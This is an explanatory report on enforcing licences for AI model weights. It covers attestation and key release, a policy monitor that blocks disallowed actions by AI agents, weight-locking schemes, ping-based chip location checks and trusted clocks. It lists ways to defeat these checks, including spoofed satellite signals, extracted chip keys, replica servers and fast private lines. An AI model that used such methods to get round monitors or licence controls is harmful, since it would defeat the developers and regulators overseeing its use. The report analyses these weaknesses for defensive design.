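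Attestation also describes the software as it was at start-up, and the hospital may care more about what the model does afterwards. Duddu and colleagues address this for AI agents, which can use other programs. Their system, built on Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, writes a policy for each request that lists the tools and system functions the agent may use. A monitor inside the protected environment checks each action against that policy, blocks any action the policy doesn't allow and keeps a signed record. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time. A developer could use the same method to enforce a ban on certain uses, which a check at start-up cannot do.

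### Whom each party still has to trust

In its 2026 reference architecture, NVIDIA divides a deployment like the hospital's among seven parties. These five matter most for the licence:

| Party | What the others rely on it for | What they do not trust it with |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Choosing the approved software and writing the release policy | The hospital's servers, stored data and logs |
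| Hospital, as owner of the data | Deciding who may use the model and which data go in | Unencrypted weights and their key |
| Technicians running the servers | Starting the image correctly and keeping it running | Weights, key and the contents of protected memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Correct measurements and prompt patches | Production keys, unless it also runs the key service |
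| Key-release authority | Applying the policy and keeping an audit log | Administrative control of the servers |

NVIDIA expects the hospital and the developer to agree on signed files, permitted network connections, logging rules and the release policy. They do not have to read each other's source code, but NVIDIA says a source review or an outside audit may be worthwhile in high-assurance deployments, especially where the code handles customers' data.

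The hospital has good reason to ask for one. NVIDIA states that its design does not protect against a malicious image from the model's provider, or against an application that logs the data it handles. The developer's program reads patient records in memory that the hospital cannot inspect, so the encryption that hides the weights from the hospital also hides what the program does with the records. The hospital's main safeguard is its control of the network, which lets it block every connection it doesn't need.

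A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic deals with this problem more fully. It aims to let the model's owner, the data's owner and the company providing the computers each keep their secrets without trusting the other two. The hospital fills the last two roles. The program that loads the model contains no secrets, so everyone can read its source code. Each party can then compile that code and compare the result with the image that the server will run. If the two match exactly, the hospital knows that the image contains only the code it read. Not every program compiles to the same file each time, so the paper also suggests analysing the compiled program or using one that a third party has built and checked.

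All parties still have to trust the chip manufacturers. If a manufacturer's private signing key leaked, anyone who had it could forge a report from an approved machine.

The location of the key service matters almost as much as its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three arrangements:

- A cloud company's key service is the easiest to set up. But someone who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights.
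- A key service on the developer's own machine removes that danger. The developer must then build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect the connection to it.
- A key service inside the protected environment never lets the key out at all. It is the hardest to build, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

NVIDIA's procedure puts the key service on the customer's premises, so the hospital's building would hold both the weights and the key to them. The ward could keep using the model if the internet connection failed, but a hospital administrator who gained control of the key service could ignore the expiry date. A developer worried that its customer might do this should run the service itself or choose a neutral company to run it. The hospital would then need an outside connection once a day to renew the lease.

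For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and follow the research organisation RAND, which recommends that the protected environment generate the keys and never release them. They also suggest that the developer could destroy its unencrypted copy of the weights, or train the model inside a protected environment from the start, so that even its staff could not take the weights. If a key service has to hold such a key outside that environment, they propose connecting the service only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights.

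### What confidential mode costs in speed

Published measurements of the cost range from almost nothing to more than a third of a machine's output.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two language models on a single H100 in Google's cloud, with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode lengthened the average response time by 21% for the smaller model, Mistral-7B, and by 27% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It reduced total output by about 15% for Mistral and 17.5% for Qwen. The paper gives these reductions as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the confidential speed instead of the normal one. With confidential mode on, the larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

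On NVIDIA's newer B200, the performance loss can be much smaller. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. Both work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but their explanation of the cause is detailed enough for others to test.

The researchers found that the GPU calculates as fast as before and that the delay comes from communication. A processor sends a GPU its work as a series of small jobs. In confidential mode, the processor encrypts each instruction, which raised the time to submit one job from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. They tested this with a program that imitates a language model and submits about 181 jobs at each step. Confidential mode made the program 2.41 times slower, but only 1.04 times slower when they bundled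 all the jobs into one submission.

GPUs encrypt the data they send each other, which slows them down even with bundling. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs, which involves far more of this traffic, lost 10–13%.

Suppose the hospital would need 20 servers without confidential mode. With a 3% loss it would need 21, and with the 17.5% loss on the H100 it would need 25. The four-server difference is a serious expense, so the hospital should test its own model before ordering. The studies used different chips, models and software, and Wang, Waqas and Smith did not trace where the time went, so it is unclear how much of the difference better settings would remove. Both studies measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

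### Locks built into the model

Encryption does not protect weights that leak after they are decrypted, so some researchers have tried to build a lock into the model itself that makes a stolen copy give useless answers.

One approach is to withhold a few important weights and use them as the key. *SoK*, a survey of security for AI models on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a system called NNSplitter that withholds 0.002% of a model's weights. Without them, the model's accuracy falls to 10%. This protection may fail when the owner updates the model, because further training can adjust the remaining weights so that the model works without the missing ones.

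Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, designed a lock called AdaLoc to survive updates. It works like this:

1. The owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. The owner copies the weights of the top 5% into the key and replaces them with zeros in the model.
3. An authorised user writes the missing values back, which restores the model.
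4. To update the model, the owner retrains only the weights in the key and sends out a new key. The other 95% never change.

This could make the hospital's updates much smaller, because the developer could adapt the model to the hospital's style of report and send only the new key.

The researchers give a mathematical argument for why removing so few weights does so much damage. It uses a bound on how much the model's outputs vary. Under simplifying assumptions about the weights, zeroing the largest 5% in every layer multiplies the bound's main term by at most 0.95 per layer, or at most 0.95^50 (about 0.08) over 50 layers. Shrinking every output by the same factor would leave the model's top answer unchanged, so this argument doesn't prove that the locked model is useless, and the experiments are better evidence.

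In the main comparison, the researchers adapted an image classifier to new sets of pictures and then tested it without the key. On a set with 100 categories, where guessing gives 1%, the classifier was still between 76% and 87% accurate with three older locks, but only 1.02% accurate with AdaLoc. Authorised users of AdaLoc got 88.88%. The comparison favours AdaLoc somewhat, because the designers of the older locks had assumed that the model would not change. Authorised users sometimes got worse results when the owner could retrain only the key. On a test of sentiment in tweets, one language model scored 66.2% this way, against 74.5% with full retraining.

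The researchers also simulated a thief who has the locked model and up to a fifth of the relevant training data. Retraining the model recovered at most 28.3% accuracy on pictures of clothing, compared with 92.6% for authorised users, and at most 6.1% on the set with 100 categories. Both figures are too low to be useful but well above guessing. The study didn't test a thief who has more data or one who exploits the rule for choosing the key. A thief can also see exactly which weights are missing, because they appear as zeros.

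It is unclear whether AdaLoc would work for the hospital. The researchers tested it on models that sort pictures or short texts into categories, and they warn that models which generate text may spread their abilities more evenly across the weights. The key would also be far larger than an ordinary encryption key, which takes up 32 bytes. For a model with 70 billion weights, 5% is 3.5 billion numbers, or about 7 gigabytes at two bytes each. The key also needs protected hardware, since anyone who copies it can unlock every copy of that version of the model. A new key does not make the old one expire, because the other 95% of the weights never change and the old key should still restore the old version.

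Another approach ties the weights to one app or one device. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, which scrambles the weights of an AI model on a phone so that only the app it came with can use them. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added about half a second to their start-up time. But the check runs in software on the user's own phone, where a determined user can study and alter it.

*Tessera*, the design that encrypts each model's key for a single chip, puts the check into hardware. The chip decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as it needs them, so main memory only ever holds them encrypted. It also checks that the request comes from the approved app. *Tessera* projects a loss of only 1.6% of memory speed, though nobody has yet manufactured the chip. Such a device could work for years without contacting a key service, which would suit a scanner in a rural clinic. But the developer could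 not easily withdraw permission, and if the chip failed, the clinic would need a new copy of the key for the replacement chip.

The most rigid lock is to build the weights into the chip's circuits at the factory. The start-up Taalas has made such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, to gain speed rather than secrecy. If a secret model were built in this way, the customer would never receive a file of the weights. A thief would have to take the chip apart and read its circuits under a microscope, which is slow and expensive but only has to succeed once. The developer could not correct the weights after manufacture, so a hospital with an outdated model would need new chips. Building in the weights does not limit where or when the chip works, so someone who steals it can use it straight away unless it has another lock.

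### What each lock still protects after a leak

The effect of a leak depends on whether the thief gets the locked form of the model or the complete weights.

| Lock | If the locked form leaks | If the complete weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| Key release after attestation | The file is unreadable without the key | Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model |
| Withheld weights, as in AdaLoc | The model gives nearly random answers, but the thief has most of its weights and can try retraining | The same |
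| Weights tied to one device | The file is unreadable on any other device | The same |
| Weights etched into a chip | The customer has no file to leak, but a stolen chip still works | The same, without needing the etched chip |

An encrypted file is the safest of these to lose. If someone stole the hospital's disk in October, before the key service had released any key, the developer could encrypt the weights again with a new key and delete the old one. A thief who steals a model locked by AdaLoc gets much more, including the model's structure and about 95% of its weights, and may later find better ways to retrain it.

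The two methods can work together. The developer could remove some of the model's weights, encrypt the rest, and release the removed weights only to a protected environment that never lets them out. A thief who broke the encryption would still have an incomplete model. This would not help if the protected environment failed, because the complete model has to exist there in some form to answer questions.

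The complete weights could also leak from the developer, whose unencrypted copy may be easier to steal. Huang and colleagues describe a watermark that still helps after such a leak. The watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that the owner can detect by querying a suspect model. It does not stop anyone from using the stolen copy, but the developer could use it in court to show where the model came from.

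## Checking where a machine is

When the hospital's server requested its key on 9 November, the key service relied on a separate location check made at 5:30 that morning. The hospital's technicians control the building, the power supply and the network connection, so the check has to work even if they lie.

Most research on this problem comes from people trying to stop chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025. An official checking whether a chip is still in Malaysia needs the same measurement as a developer checking whether a server is still in the hospital's country.

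### Satellites, networks and inspectors

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares ways of locating a chip from a distance. The table's precision figures for satellites, radio surroundings and pings come from that report.

| Method | What it shows if everyone is honest | Typical precision | How someone can falsify it |
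|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Where the antenna is | 3–100 m | Imitation signals, or an antenna far from the server |
| Radio or network surroundings | Which transmitters or networks are nearby | 50–500 m in cities | False reports of the surroundings, or relayed traffic |
| On-site inspection | Which machines are in the room that day | One room | Replicas, or machines brought in for the visit |
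| Video inspection | What the camera sees | One room | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Ping-based verification | The greatest possible distance from a trusted server | 10–1,000 km | A copied signing key close to that server |

IAPS estimates that faking satellite positioning signals costs about $200. The real signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The hospital would need an antenna on the roof and a cable down to the server, and its technicians would control both. Signals from Europe's Galileo satellites that are authenticated would be harder to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document that builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, suggests using them for data centres near borders. Authenticated signals would show that the antenna had received a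 genuine signal, but the server could still be somewhere else.

A phone can find its position from the cell towers and wi-fi routers around it. AI servers usually lack the radio this requires, and a dishonest operator could make a server report routers that aren't there. A server's internet address gives a rougher estimate, with the same weaknesses as when a provider uses a customer's address to locate them.

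Mark Tehranipoor, a co-founder of the chip-security company Caspia, describes a different method in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Neighbouring machines keep pinging each other to detect if one is removed. This shows that the machines are together but not where they are, so an owner could defeat it by moving them all at once.

An inspector can see the actual machines, but visits are expensive and don't show where the machines will be the next day. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that companies can pass an audit by displaying non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. An inspector could guard against replicas by making each chip sign a new random number during the visit. The real chips would still pass this test if the owner brought them back for the day, so Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip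 Security Act* that inspections must come at random or at very short notice. Video inspections cost less, but Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that they are easier to fake, for instance with synthetic footage.

Ping-based location verification uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. A landmark sends the machine a random number, the machine signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. This is much less precise than the other methods, but it relies on the speed of light, which the hospital's technicians cannot change.

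### How the reply time limits the distance

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets its reply after a time *t*. In that time the signal has gone out and come back, so it has covered at least twice the distance *d* between the landmark and the machine. If the signal can travel no faster than *v*, then 2*d* is at most *v* × *t*, which gives

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If a message sent from Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the machine is within 600 km of Singapore, or within 400 km if the signal went through fibre.

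Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds at light speed, or 26 through fibre, so the 4-millisecond reply rules out Hong Kong. But it doesn't prove that the machine is in Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 400 km. Timings from more landmarks can narrow the area. Each timing gives a circle on the map, and the machine must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

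Almost everything that happens to a signal on the way delays it. Cables take detours, routers queue traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An operator who wants to hide the machine's location can add delay by holding the reply back, and a VPN adds some by lengthening the route, but no equipment can remove the time the signal needs to cover the distance.

A fast reply therefore proves that the machine is near, but a slow reply doesn't show where it is. A machine that takes 40 milliseconds to answer a message from Singapore could be in Hong Kong, or it could be a street away on a congested network. AI Frontiers points out that deliberate delay would produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations, which might prompt a regulator to investigate, though the regulator still wouldn't know where to look. A rule that penalised operators only when their machines were shown to be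 in a forbidden country would catch hardly anyone, because operators could delay the replies. The rule has to require operators to prove that each machine is somewhere permitted.

For the hospital, the relevant distance is from the landmark to the nearest border. If that distance is 140 km and the signal travels through ordinary fibre, a reply within 1.4 milliseconds proves that the server is inside the country. If the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.9 milliseconds.

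The developer has to choose between these limits. The fibre limit is easier for an honest hospital to meet, but microwave links and newer hollow fibres carry signals at nearly the speed of light. Some designs assume even slower signals. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends one in which landmarks ping each other to measure how delay relates to distance on real networks. A curve that about 95% of the measurements stay below is then used to convert each delay into a maximum distance. This makes the circles smaller, but the curve describes ordinary traffic, and an operator can arrange a faster connection. IAPS warns that a private fibre line, free of congestion and detours, would make a machine look closer than it is. Leasing such a line across a border is expensive and leaves records, so it would suit a government more than a smuggler with a few servers.

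A similar problem arises if the landmark subtracts an allowance for the time the chip takes to sign. For each millisecond an operator cuts from the signing time, the chip can be 100 km of fibre farther from the landmark than it appears.

Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip that times its own pings to well-known servers is easy to fool in a private data centre. The owner can set up impostors of those servers in the same building, making the chip appear to be only a few milliseconds from Google. The servers' replies therefore need authentication too. If the landmark does the timing instead and signs the result, the owner can't tamper with the clock or impersonate the landmark.

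### Published errors and difficult borders

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested distance bounds on rented GPUs. They first tried a machine advertised as in Sofia, using timings from 30 landmarks. The tightest bound placed the machine within 3,168 km of a landmark. The timings ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

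They did much better with RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices. For an NVIDIA B200 GPU, 169 devices responded. One reported a reply too fast for its registered position, so the researchers discarded it as wrongly registered. The other 168 placed the GPU within 44 km of the data centre the provider named, and ruled out all 11 false locations. The closest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the GPU was at most 79 km away through fibre. For an older V100 GPU the figure was 270 km, because the nearest usable device was much further away. The researchers could check both results only against the provider's claim, so these figures measure agreement with that claim more than distance from the GPU's true location.

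Studies of machines at known locations give similar results. The unsigned design document cites work by Kohls and Diaz in Europe, with 80 landmarks, and by Sheng and colleagues in the United States, with 450. Both located machines to within about 100 km. The document gives the Kohls and Diaz figure as a median, so up to half of their estimates could have been worse. A distance bound is a better basis for a licence than an estimate of the most likely place, which can be wrong in any direction. The bound is less precise, but a correct one never excludes the machine's true location.

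Ping-based verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), which repeats the figure from another outlet, adds that the method therefore cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so a tenant renting it from abroad would pass the check.

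An error of 30 km or even 100 km does no harm in most of a large country, but it can matter near a border. The design document calls for especially dense landmarks between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas. Central Seoul is only about 50 km from North Korea, so a landmark there would have to get a reply over fibre within half a millisecond to prove that a machine was south of the border. Slow routers or a slow signature could each use up that time. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) points out that someone who knew where the landmarks were could also put smuggled chips in places where the circles don't show which country a machine is in.

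Honest users can also fail the location check. In places with less developed networks, an internet provider may send traffic between two towns through another country, which makes a nearby machine look distant. The design document proposes taking about 20 timings in a row, using the fastest, and repeating the process over hours or days before accusing anyone. A hospital waiting for a key can't wait days, but it can try again immediately. If the limit is based on the speed of light, the developer can safely allow retries, because a machine that is too far away will fail however often it tries.

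The cost depends mainly on the number of landmarks, and the published figures are hard to reconcile. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites IAPS as saying that 100 to 500 servers would be needed at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. R Street Institute cites a range of 39 to 500 landmarks from CSET's work. At $25,000 each, even 39 would cost almost $1 million a year. The low estimate makes more sense if the landmarks run on shared cloud servers, as they did in a demonstration with NVIDIA H100 chips that Transformer mentions. A developer with one hospital to check would need only a handful of landmarks.

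### Whose reply the landmark receives

A landmark locates whatever holds the key that signed the random number. Most GPUs cannot communicate over a network themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same server relays their messages. This is safe as long as the GPU does the signing. If the processor were in Singapore and the GPU in Hong Kong, each message would have to travel between the two cities, and the reply would arrive too late.

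This reasoning fails if someone extracts the GPU's key. They could put the key on a cheap computer near the landmark and move the GPU anywhere in the world. The computer would sign every random number correctly and on time, so the landmark's measurement would accurately describe that computer's location instead of the GPU's.

Copying the key is difficult. James Petrie, a specialist in chip security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's key is on the chip and very hard to remove. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, respond that someone with laboratory equipment might be able to read the key, because NVIDIA's protections do not cover advanced physical attacks. If every chip has a different key, a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each chip, which means 10,000 times for 10,000 chips but only eight times for a single server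 with eight GPUs.

### Recognising a chip by its fingerprint

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Nobody can copy these differences to another machine, as they could a key. Tee and Happel's program makes the chip's many processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they succeed, which differs from chip to chip.

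If the program always ran the same race, the owner could record the result once and replay it after moving the chip. The program therefore starts from a number, called a seed, that changes which parts of each unit race and how long they wait. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, a landmark would send one unused seed at a time and check both the fingerprint and how long the reply took.

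The researchers rented 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and ran the program on each one ten times with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. In another test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

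These are good results for such a simple program, but 24 chips is a small sample. If the true error rate were 1.5%, the top of the interval, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would give 1,500 wrong answers. The researchers have also not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or is moved.

Timing is a more serious problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the round trip from Singapore to Hong Kong through fibre takes about 26 milliseconds, less than 1% of that. An owner who made the program run 1% faster could therefore move the chip to Hong Kong without delaying the reply. Tee and Happel recognise this and suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs so that nobody can prepare for all of them. The programs would also have to be much quicker to work with landmarks.

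Making the record would also take time. Daily checks for five years would use up about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would spend nearly 12 hours fingerprinting each chip before selling it.

Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint, a map of how long each part of the chip takes to reach each region of its memory. On one GPU the map barely changed during six hours at full load, and it distinguished that GPU perfectly from another. But the two were different models, so the test doesn't show that the map can distinguish chips of the same model. Their landmarks timed the server's network connection separately. The certificate binds the two results together so that nobody can alter one later, but this doesn't prove that the GPU and the network connection were in the same place.

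### CSET's comparison of pings and inspections

In October 2026 CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of which tracking methods export officials should accept. The study covered on-site, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, and location by satellite, network and ping, and assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

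Only on-site inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods with the number of diverted chips each would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as on-site inspection in every scenario. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move, so it helps that the result doesn't depend on a single guess. But all the scenarios use the same model, so any mistake in it would affect them all.

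The comparison applies to a regulator with a small staff and chips to find in many countries. A developer whose one customer is a hospital might reasonably pay an inspector to visit it twice a year. The visits would confirm that the signing keys were still inside real GPUs, which pings cannot do, and pings would check the location between visits. CSET likewise regards inspections as a useful supplement, and Avellar suggests sending an inspector when a ping result looks wrong. Avellar also points out that pings reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because those chips are not yet running.

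R Street Institute objects that the system could make the chips it tracks less secure. It says CSET considered putting the signing function in ordinary software, firmware or hardware, and chose firmware because software, though cheapest, is the least secure option and new hardware would not cover chips already sold. R Street Institute argues that this choice would open a network path into the protected part of the chip and defeat the purpose of protecting it. That seems too strong, because such chips already answer attestation requests from outside, and answering a ping does not require access to the data they are processing. But new code in the most trusted part of a chip can still contain mistakes. Attackers could also knock the landmarks offline and so make compliant machines fail their checks.

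### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA already has software that estimates where its chips are, called Fleet Intelligence. Data centres can install this free service to monitor their GPUs, and NVIDIA described it as optional when announcing it in December 2025. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, which carried a Reuters report, the software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. A company official said the location estimate would be about as good as those of other internet-based services. That sounds more like an estimate of a chip's likely location than a strict limit on its distance from the servers.

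On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no starting date, list of chips or consequence for refusing.

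One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped get its orders approved (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence gives weaker evidence about older chips. It offers attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but can only monitor the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The tool therefore does not itself prove which Hopper chip a location estimate describes.

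### Making location a condition for the key

The hospital's key service could combine a ping with the attestation it already requires. The exchange might go like this:

1. The server asks for the model's key and sends its attestation, which includes the GPU's public key.
2. The key service asks a landmark near the hospital to check that GPU.
3. The landmark sends a new random number and starts its clock.
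4. The GPU signs the number. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops its clock and sends the key service a signed statement of the time taken and the public key that matched the signature.
5. The key service works out the greatest possible distance and checks that the whole circle lies inside the licensed country. It also checks that the public key is the one in the attestation.
6. If everything matches, the key service releases the model's key as before.

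Without the comparison of public keys in step 5, the hospital could send the attestation from a server abroad and have a different machine, in the right country, answer the landmark.

This procedure would also fix a weakness in the licence described earlier, which accepts any location check from the past 24 hours. A server could pass at 5:30, cross a border by lorry, and still get the key that evening. A ping takes milliseconds, so the key service could run a new check at every start and every lease renewal instead of accepting an old one. Moving a server normally means switching it off, which clears the decrypted weights from its memory, so the server would have to pass again at its new location before running the model.

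No deployed system appears to release a model's key based on a measured location. NVIDIA's key-release procedure checks the chips and their software, while Fleet Intelligence provides location evidence for audits. The closest suggestion to combining the two comes from Best, who told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip with a suitable security processor could include authenticated timings in its start-up process. The chip could then establish, to a limited degree, that it was in North America rather than north-east Asia.

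Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the same publication that verification adds no real new target for attackers, but that the power to shut chips down remotely could add one. A location condition on a model's key gives much less power, because it affects only that model.

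## Expiry dates, permitted hours and trusted clocks

The hospital's licence ends on 31 December. When a server asks for the model's key, the key service checks the date on its own clock, which the hospital cannot change. A server that already has the key is harder to control because the nearest clock belongs to the hospital, which can change it.

### Dates, hours, budgets and leases

A licence can set an expiry date, after which permission ends for good, or permitted hours, which start and end every day. A usage budget allows a fixed amount of work instead of limiting time, but users can cheat it in much the same way. A lease is a permission that lapses after a short fixed period unless someone renews it.

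| Limit | Example | What someone has to measure | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Until 31 December 2026 | The date | Midnight comes at different moments in different countries |
| Permitted hours | 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays | The local time of day | A job starts at 16:59 |
| Budget of use | 100,000 summaries | The work done so far on all machines | Someone copies the machine halfway through |
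| Lease | 24 hours, renewable | The time since the last renewal | The server restarts while the network is down |

The hospital's sample policy gave its expiry as 31 December 2026, 23:59, without a time zone. If the developer is in California and the hospital is in Germany, their midnights are nine hours apart. Dates written in figures can cause larger errors. Ghosh (2024), in *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, asked for help with a Microsoft speech model that a customer was testing offline. The software had warned that the licence had three days left and gave the expiry as "02/11/2024 00:00:00". An American would read that as 11 February and most Europeans as 2 November. On either reading, the licence expires as the day begins, so the last usable day is the one before. Microsoft sets its deadline for cancelling a yearly plan at midnight UTC, which avoids the time-zone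 problem.

If the contract sets permitted hours, it must also cover work in progress when they end. Suppose the hospital may use the model until 17:00, and at 16:59 on a Friday a clerk submits 4,000 records that take 30 seconds each. If any job that starts in time may finish, this one runs until 02:19 on Sunday. If everything stops at 17:00, the model may leave a summary half written. It would be better to check the time before each record and allow a minute or two to finish the current one.

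The contract also has to name a time zone. A window of 09:00 to 17:00 in New York runs from 06:00 to 14:00 in Los Angeles, so staff there would lose most of their afternoon. London is normally five hours ahead of New York, but only four between 25 October and 1 November 2026, because the UK and the US change their clocks on different dates. A night window of 22:00 to 06:00 normally lasts eight hours, but it lasts seven on the night the clocks go forward and nine on the night they go back.

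### Exam hours and quiet hours

Some hosted models are already restricted at certain hours. The largest example occurs during China's national university entrance exam, the gaokao, held over several days each June.

In 2025 Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours, according to *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos but refused to answer questions about test papers. The restrictions returned in 2026. For *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, a report for a Shenzhen news service, 伍 and 霍 (2026) tried the apps outside an exam site on 7 June. At 8:30, before the exam began, they sent Doubao a picture of a mock paper. On one phone it replied that the function was closed and would reopen after each session. On another it rejected the picture as unacceptable. Once the exam had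 started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same paper.

The companies can enforce these hours easily because the models run on their own machines and the whole of China uses one official time. Deciding what to block is harder. Turning off all photo recognition is simple, but it also affects people who aren't taking the exam. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that the restrictions inadvertently affected some university students. Refusing only test papers affects fewer people, but the software has to recognise a test paper, and it also catches mock papers, as the Shenzhen test showed. Neither method identifies the exam candidates, who make up less than 1% of China's population. About 12.9 million people registered in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

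It is unclear how far the companies acted on orders. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that in late May Doubao's customer service expected to suspend photo-based problem-solving but had not yet received an official notice. Baidu had received no instruction either. Three days later, state television reported that the main platforms would stay open but restrict exam-related functions by time slot, as would homework apps (Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026)).

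Some Chinese internet users asked why the block was necessary, since exam halls already ban phones and use signal jammers. Shan (2026) reports in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* that Xie Yongjiang, an internet-law specialist, argued that AI could greatly magnify even a tiny gap in security. The block gives some protection if a candidate smuggles in a connected device, but it does not affect the open-weight versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, which people can run on their own machines at any hour.

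OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes "quiet hours", during which a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. The setting is off by default, but a parent who has linked their account to the teenager's can turn it on and schedule one or more blocks of time. A separate setting, "study hours", leaves ChatGPT available but starts most new conversations in a tutoring mode.

Quiet hours depend on the teenager's cooperation, since either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. The parent then gets a notification and can no longer manage the settings. OpenAI also warns that changes to some parental controls may apply only to new conversations, so a conversation already under way may be unaffected, as with the job that starts at 16:59.

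### Why the developer cannot rely on the hospital's clock

A computer counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal from the time it is switched on, and its operating system converts that count into a date with the help of a time server. *SoK: State of the time* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of clock security, explains that an attacker can make a clock jump backwards or forwards, or run too fast or too slowly. The hospital's administrators control the operating system, so they could keep the date at 30 December.

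A trusted execution environment hides the model's key from the administrators, but it does not automatically provide a trustworthy clock. *TriHaRd* (2025), a design for trusted time, describes how the software that manages virtual machines can shift or rescale the counter each virtual machine reads. This has a legitimate use when a virtual machine has to move to a processor whose counter shows a different value. Intel's older protected environment, SGX, once had a trusted time function, but that function has been deprecated since 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025).

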